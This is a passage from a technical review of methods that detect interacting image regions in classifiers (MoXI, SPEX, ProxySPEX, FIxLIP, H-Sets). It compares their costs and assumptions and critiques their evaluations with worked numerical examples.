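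Deng and colleagues also compared masking random patches with masking only the edges of the image. Networks that favoured large contexts did much better when the centre stayed intact, which the researchers interpret as a sign that these networks rely on the overall structure of objects. But the object is usually in the centre, so masking the edges also leaves more of it visible.

### Few interactions can still be large ones

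An additive map can be inaccurate even when a classifier's scores can be written with very few terms. A classifier that responds only when all ten patches are visible needs one term, but the best additive fit to its 1,024 scores explains only 1% of the variance. By contrast, an additive map is exact for a classifier that sums separate contributions from the ten patches, although that classifier needs ten terms.

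The lowest average that Zhang and colleagues found, 10.2 salient terms, could therefore come from a nearly additive model or from one dominated by interactions. A network with all 45 possible pair interactions could still have an accurate additive map if each interaction were tiny compared with the separate effects. Judging a map requires knowing how much of the variation in the scores the ten single-region terms explain alone.

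## Finding interacting regions in full-size images

With ten patches, a computer can try every mask. A standard vision transformer splits an image into 196 patches, which can be masked in about 10^59 ways. These patches form 19,110 pairs, 1.2 million groups of three and 2.3 billion groups of five.

Measuring every pair once is still feasible. With all other patches visible, it takes 19,307 runs: one on the full image, 196 with one patch hidden and 19,110 with two hidden. That takes 34 seconds at 570 images per second, the speed Brendel and Bethge reported for a ResNet-50. But the results hold for only that context, and a pair's interaction can change sign in another. Averaging each pair's interaction over 100 random contexts, with four runs per context, would take 7.6 million runs and nearly four hours for one photograph.

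Several recent methods cut this cost by assuming something about which interactions exist.

### MoXI: growing one set of patches

*Identifying Important Group of Pixels using Interactions* (Sumiyasu, Kawamoto and Kera, 2024) avoids listing pairs. Its method, MoXI, starts from a fully masked image. At each step, it tries revealing each hidden patch and keeps the one that gives the highest score, stopping when the classifier gives the correct label. A deletion version starts from the full image and greedily hides patches until the label changes.

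The link to interactions is a short piece of algebra. If A is the set of patches chosen so far, the value of adding patch b is its score alone plus its interaction with A as a unit:

[v(b) − v(none)] + [v(A+b) − v(A) − v(b) + v(none)] = v(A+b) − v(A)

Most of the terms cancel, so MoXI only has to find the patch that raises the current score most, without calculating any interactions. Sumiyasu and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithm looks trivial in hindsight, but note that earlier maps ranked patches by their Shapley values alone and so often picked several patches with the same information.

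Greedy choice can also miss the best set of regions. In the bird example, the wing scores 2 alone and the beak and eye score 1 each, so MoXI picks the wing first. Its best set of two then scores 3, although the beak and eye together score 6. The problem is more severe with the car classifiers. Insertion can miss both wheels if the classifier needs both, because adding just one leaves the score at zero. Deletion can miss them if one wheel is enough, because removing just one from the full image doesn't lower the score. Running both versions helps, because each handles the case that the other misses.

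Revealing all 196 patches takes 196 + 195 + … + 1 = 19,306 runs, but MoXI usually stops early. Insertion stopped after a median of six patches, which takes 1,161 runs. On average, insertion took 0.60 seconds per image and deletion took 1.34 seconds, while estimating Shapley values took 17.9 seconds.

Sumiyasu and colleagues tested MoXI on 1,000 ImageNet photographs that a small vision transformer had classified correctly. They removed patches by dropping tokens.

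| Ranking | Accuracy with 4% of the image visible |
|---|---|
| MoXI | 90% |
| Shapley values | 25% |
| Attention rollout | 4% |
| Grad-CAM | 2% |

Attention rollout builds a map from the network's attention weights. The gap is large, but MoXI selects patches by trying the same kind of masked images that are used in the test. The Shapley values also came from only 200 sampled contexts, so sampling error may explain part of their poor result.

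A fairer test added noise or fog to the patches in MoXI's deletion order instead of removing them. Accuracy still fell faster than with the other rankings, but with small adversarial changes, attention rollout did slightly better than MoXI.

Another test, which had a known answer, used images of four handwritten digits. The network had to add the digits, counting repeats once, so 8, 8, 5 and 4 make 17. Ranking the digits by their separate contributions reveals both 8s first, while MoXI should reveal one 8 and then the 5. With two or three digits visible, the network was more accurate when MoXI had picked them. Black masks are also less of a problem here because the digits already have a black background.

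In a photograph of a duck, insertion selected patches of sea as well as duck, and Sumiyasu and colleagues conclude that the classifier needs both. The deletion map for another photograph highlighted only the object. Insertion shows that some sea helps when only a few patches of duck are visible, but not that the sea matters when the whole duck is visible.

### SPEX and ProxySPEX: betting on a short list

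If only a few groups of regions matter, it should be possible to find them without testing every group. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, do this with Fourier coefficients, another way of rewriting the table of masked scores. The coefficient of a group T is

the average, over all masks S, of v(S) × (−1)^(number of regions of T visible in S)

For the bird's beak and eye, the scores with both or neither visible add up to 0 + 2 + 6 + 14 = 22, and those with exactly one visible add up to 1 + 1 + 3 + 3 = 8. The coefficient is (22 − 8)/8 = 1.75, which is a quarter of the pair's Banzhaf interaction of 7.

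Harsanyi dividends would describe the same table, but irregularities in the scores accumulate in the dividends of larger groups. This doesn't happen with Fourier coefficients, because each one averages over all the scores. Kang and colleagues say this accumulation is why an earlier algorithm based on dividends failed in practice.

SPEX finds the large coefficients in three steps:

1. It scores the input under a structured family of masks. These scores reveal only sums of coefficients, sorted into 256 bins. If few coefficients are large, most bins contain at most one of them.
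2. It repeats the family with certain regions switched between visible and masked. A coefficient changes sign if the switch affects an odd number of regions in its group. An error-correcting code determines which regions to switch, so the pattern of signs spells out the group.
3. It uses three such families with different bins. A coefficient found in one family helps to untangle the bins of the others.

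With the paper's settings, which aim at groups of up to about five regions, the search takes roughly 3 × 256 × 5 × log₂(n) runs, or about 29,000 for 196 patches. That is more than measuring every pair in one context takes, but the search also covers the 2.3 billion groups of five.

SPEX was built for language models, and its measured results are for text. On long inputs it reconstructed the models' outputs up to 20% better than additive methods. The only evidence for images is one example, in which SPEX found an interaction between patches that a vision-language model needed to answer correctly.

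*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduced the number of runs about tenfold by also assuming that a group with a large coefficient usually contains smaller groups with large coefficients. In a check of this assumption on 20 film reviews and 20 captioned images, on average over 80% of the groups made by removing one member from an important group were also important.

Their algorithm scores random masks and trains gradient-boosted trees to predict the scores. These are small decision trees that each correct the errors of the ones before. Analysing the trees takes little compute, so their Fourier coefficients can be calculated exactly, and about 200 of them are enough. The paper uses between 2 and 8 times n × log₂(n) masks, which would be about 3,000 to 12,000 for n = 196 patches.

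The hierarchy is weaker evidence about the network than it seems, because Fourier coefficients form a hierarchy even when the only effect is a joint one. The bird's three-way effect of 6 changes the coefficient of every set of its regions, including single regions, by plus or minus 0.75. A network that responded only to beak, eye and wing together would therefore pass the hierarchy test perfectly.

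This also makes the known failure less worrying for images. The trees did badly on artificial functions with large coefficients for groups of five and none for smaller groups. Such a function depends on whether an odd or even number of the five regions is visible, which would be an unlikely way for a classifier to recognise a bird. A more realistic problem is the lawn of ten interchangeable patches described earlier. Neither method would give it much weight, because random masks almost never hide all of it.

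ProxySPEX's image test used CLIP, a network that scores how well a caption matches a picture, on 50 captioned photographs. The regions were 48 image patches plus the words of the caption, and masking set the patches to zero. ProxySPEX reached the same accuracy as SPEX in about a fifth of the time. It also kept improving with more masks, while an additive fit levelled off. (The paper's other image experiment, on CIFAR-10, concerns interactions between training photographs rather than regions.)

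### FIxLIP: pairs of patches and words

Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues (2025) chose networks such as CLIP because one encoder turns the image into a list of numbers, another does the same for the caption, and the score is the similarity of the two lists. Their method, FIxLIP, described in *Explaining Similarity in Vision–Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions*, fits this score with a constant, one number per patch or word, and one number per pair.

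The fit is ordinary least squares on random masks, in which each patch or word is visible with probability p. With p = 0.5, the fit gives the Faith-Banzhaf index. A higher p leaves more of the input intact, so the masked images look less unusual, but even with p = 0.7, about 59 of 196 patches are blank.

Because images and captions have separate encoders, each masked image and each masked caption needs encoding only once, and comparing any pair then takes almost no computation. For 196 patches and 30 words, the paper's rule gives about 9,500 masked images and 220 masked captions, so about 9,700 encoder runs yield 2.1 million similarity scores. In practice, this made the model's part of the calculation over 20 times faster and the whole procedure about five times faster. This shortcut requires masks that treat each region independently, and Baniecki and colleagues say nobody knows whether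 the weights for Shapley interactions can be split up in this way.

A term for two image patches depends only on the image mask, so 9,500 image masks can't determine 19,110 such terms, even with two million scores. For large inputs, FIxLIP therefore first computes additive scores, keeps the 72 patches and words with the largest ones, and fits interaction terms only for the 2,556 pairs among them.

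Filtering patches by their additive scores can remove patches with strong interactions. Suppose a patch adds 2 by itself but has an interaction of −4 with another patch. With p = 0.5, its additive score is 2 − 0.5 × 4 = 0, so the filter could drop it.

Each image in the main test combined four ImageNet photographs, and its caption listed the class names of one to four of them. A good explanation should, for example, connect the word "banana" positively to the banana and not to the tractor. The score is the share of total word–patch interaction strength that has the expected sign.

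| Method | One name in the caption | Four names in the caption |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-ECLIP (additive) | 0.68 | 0.28 |
| Shapley values (additive) | 0.70 | 0.37 |
| FIxLIP, p = 0.5 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| FIxLIP with Shapley interactions | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| XCLIP (word–patch pairs only) | 0.73 | 0.92 |

An additive map was certain to do worse when the caption had four names, because it gives each patch the same score for every word and so can't show which word the patch matches. The result shows that matching patches to words requires scores for pairs, but not that pair scores would improve the explanation of an ordinary image classifier, which has no caption.

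Pairwise interaction scores can reveal specific mistakes. In one example, the strongest interaction was between the text token "doll" and an image patch containing the printed word "dollar".

### H-Sets: pixel pairs from second derivatives

A 224 × 224 photograph has 50,176 pixels and 1.26 billion pairs of them. Mehrotra, Clifford and colleagues (2026), in *H-Sets*, look for interacting pixels without masking any. They use the Hessian, the table of second derivatives, whose entry for two inputs measures how much a tiny change in one alters the effect of a tiny change in the other. The method works like this:

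1. Segment Anything, a network that outlines objects, divides the photograph into segments.
2. Integrated Gradients scores the pixels. The highest-scoring pixel that lies in a segment becomes the seed.
3. H-Sets computes the seed's row of the Hessian and adds the inputs whose entries exceed 0.5. It then continues from the added inputs until the set has 2,000 members (3,000 for bird photographs).
4. It sets aside the segment that contained the seed and starts again, until there are five sets.
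5. Each set gets a score, and the scores form a heatmap.

A set built this way doesn't necessarily interact as a whole. For example, if the score is x₀x₁ + x₀x₂, a search from x₀ collects all three inputs, even though x₁ and x₂ don't interact and the three-way dividend is zero.

The role of the segments is also unclear. Mehrotra and colleagues write that merges happen preferentially within one segment. If so, a bird and its reflection in a pond would rarely end up in the same set, however strongly they interacted. But in the printed algorithm, the segments affect only the choice of seeds, and a set can spread across the whole image.

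### Why ReLU networks need smoothing

Most convolutional networks in this field use ReLU units, which compute max(0, z). A network made of ReLUs and linear steps is piecewise linear. Its second derivatives are zero within each linear piece and undefined where the slope changes between pieces, so the raw Hessian would show no interactions anywhere.

H-Sets replaces the sudden change at the crease with a gradual one:

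1 + z/√(z² + τ) for z below 0, and z/√(z² + τ) otherwise, with τ = 0.001

This formula's values run from 0 to 1, so it approximates ReLU's slope, although the paper presents it as a substitute for ReLU itself. Its derivative is τ/(z² + τ)^(3/2), a narrow spike at z = 0. Mehrotra and colleagues preferred the formula to SoftPlus, a more common smooth version of ReLU, because SoftPlus gave noisier interactions.

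The narrow spike limits what the Hessian can detect. In the earlier unit, max(0, beak + tail − 1), the two parts are each worth 1 and have an interaction of 1. But in the photograph z = 1, where the smoothed second derivative is only 0.001, far below the threshold of 0.5. The pair would pass only if z were within about 0.12 of the crease. Mehrotra and colleagues don't use the Hessian for scoring because it can vanish where the network's response is flat. The same objection applies to detection, because H-Sets can't score a pair it hasn't detected.

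The threshold also excludes all negative entries, and therefore most redundancy. It can also exclude regions that depend on each other. Suppose the score is −x × y, with a bright pixel x = 1, a dark pixel y = −1 and a baseline of 0 for both. The score is 1 when both pixels are present and 0 otherwise, so the interaction is 1. But the second derivative is −1, so H-Sets discards the pair.

### Does the set score measure interaction?

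Mehrotra and colleagues describe a set's score as an estimate of its Harsanyi dividend. For each of 50 to 100 random subsets T, they move along a straight path from the baseline to the photograph. At each step they measure the slope of the class score in the direction of T's pixels, and they average the absolute values of these slopes over the path. The set's score is the sum of these averages.

A dividend is an alternating sum, in which the smaller subsets cancel the separate effects. The printed score has no alternating signs. To see what difference this makes, compare an additive function with a pure interaction, using all the subsets of two inputs that change from 0 to 1:

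| | (x + y)/2 | x × y |
|---|---|---|
| Output with both inputs | 1 | 1 |
| Output with one input | 0.5 | 0 |
| Dividend of the pair | 0 | 1 |
| Average slope for x | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Average slope for y | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Average slope for x and y together | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| H-Sets score | 1.71 | 1.71 |

The two functions get the same score, although one has no interaction and the other has only interaction effects. The score therefore includes single-pixel effects and can't be used to measure interaction.

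Restoring the alternating signs wouldn't help, because the result would be 0.71 − 0.5 − 0.5 = −0.29 for both functions. The problem is that the path moves all the inputs from the baseline to the photograph together, so the slope for x includes half of the joint effect before any subsets are compared. Masking distinguishes the two functions because it changes one input while leaving the other alone.

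The example also contradicts two of the properties that the paper claims to prove. The scores are supposed to add up to no more than the change in output, but here one set gets 1.71 for a change of 1. They are also supposed to be linear, but the absolute value gives a network and its exact negative the same score. (The algorithm in the appendix leaves out the absolute value, which would instead break the claim that scores are never negative.)

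### What the H-Sets results show

The main test is ROAD, which removes the top-ranked pixels and fills the gaps with a noisy blend of their neighbours. It avoids black squares, but still relies on masked images. A higher number means a faster fall in the network's performance. These are the results for ImageNet, where Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT are additive methods:

| Network | H-Sets | MoXI | Integrated Gradients | DeepLIFT |
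|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 0.34 | 0.32 | 0.13 | 0.43 |
| ResNet101 | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.22 |
| DenseNet121 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.43 |
| MobileNetV3 | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.06 | 0.35 |

The paper compares H-Sets with DeepLIFT only in the appendix, where DeepLIFT scores better on two of the four networks. On bird photographs, H-Sets scores best on all four networks.

Much of its success may come from the seeds, which an additive method chooses. With random seeds, the score fell from 0.38 to 0.30 for DenseNet and from 0.65 to 0.50 for VGG16 on birds. Changing the Hessian threshold from 0.1 to 0.8 made almost no difference, and on MobileNet, sets of 250 inputs did better than sets of 2,000 (0.42 against 0.37). A useful control would keep the seeds but fill each set with the nearest pixels instead of the interacting ones.

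Another test in the appendix comes closer to showing whether the numbers on a map can be added. It masks random sets of pixels and correlates the drop in score with the average of the masked pixels' numbers. Mehrotra and colleagues write that H-Sets consistently did best, but on DenseNet other methods beat it for both kinds of photograph. Nearly all the correlations were close to zero. Those for H-Sets ranged from 0.009 to 0.251, so its numbers, like those of the other methods, were weak predictors of the effect of masking a random set.

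H-Sets is also slow. The paper's supplement reports average times of 16 to 46 seconds per ImageNet photograph, compared with 10 to 21 seconds for MoXI and at most a quarter of a second for Integrated Gradients. H-Sets doesn't yet work for vision transformers.

### What each method can miss

The costs below are for 196 patches, using the settings given above.

| Method | What has to be true | Cost | What it can miss |
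|---|---|---|---|
| MoXI | Good sets grow one patch at a time | Up to 19,306 runs | Patches that matter only together (insertion) or that are redundant (deletion) |
| SPEX | Few coefficients are large, mostly for small groups | About 29,000 runs | Many weak interactions, or effects of large groups |
| ProxySPEX | The same, and parts of important groups also matter | About 3,000 to 12,000 runs | Groups whose parts have no effect |
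| FIxLIP | Pairs are enough, and their members have large additive scores | About 9,700 encoder runs, with 30 words | Effects of three or more regions, and pairs that the filter drops |
| H-Sets | Interactions appear as curvature at the photograph itself | 16 to 46 seconds | Redundancy, and interactions far from a crease |

The sparsity found in the ten-patch experiments doesn't guarantee a short list of interactions for 196 patches. Assuming that interacting patches are close together is riskier for current networks, since DINOv2 needed connections between distant patches to recognise rearranged pictures.

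### Did interactions predict more than additive maps?

Butler and colleagues tested this directly by fitting both kinds of explanation to the same scores from masked inputs, then comparing their predictions for new masks. ProxySPEX predicted the scores about 15% to 25% better than an additive fit. That figure is an average over four datasets. Three are text, and the fourth is the 50 captioned photographs, where the score depends on words as well as patches.

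MoXI's gap, 90% against 25%, is much larger, but it measures how well each method picks a few patches, not how well it predicts the effect of masking others. Baniecki and colleagues compared predicted scores with actual ones. The existing methods they tested had a rank correlation of about 0.5, and FIxLIP did better when the test masks matched the masks it was fitted to. H-Sets outputs an ordinary heatmap, so its results compare one ranking of pixels with another.

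None of these experiments measures the gain from adding interactions for an ordinary image classifier with 196 patches. Adding them could help, because in the tests of WaFR described earlier, a linear model explained 61% of the variance in ResNet50's masked scores, although some of the remaining variance was estimation error.

Even if adding pair terms clearly improves the fit, the gain may come from damage done by the mask. Suppose the damage grows with the square of the number of hidden patches. A model with pair terms can fit that curve exactly and an additive model can't, even if the classifier adds up the contents of the patches independently. The comparison should therefore use at least two baselines and check whether pairs of blank sky patches get interactions as strong as those between parts of the bird.
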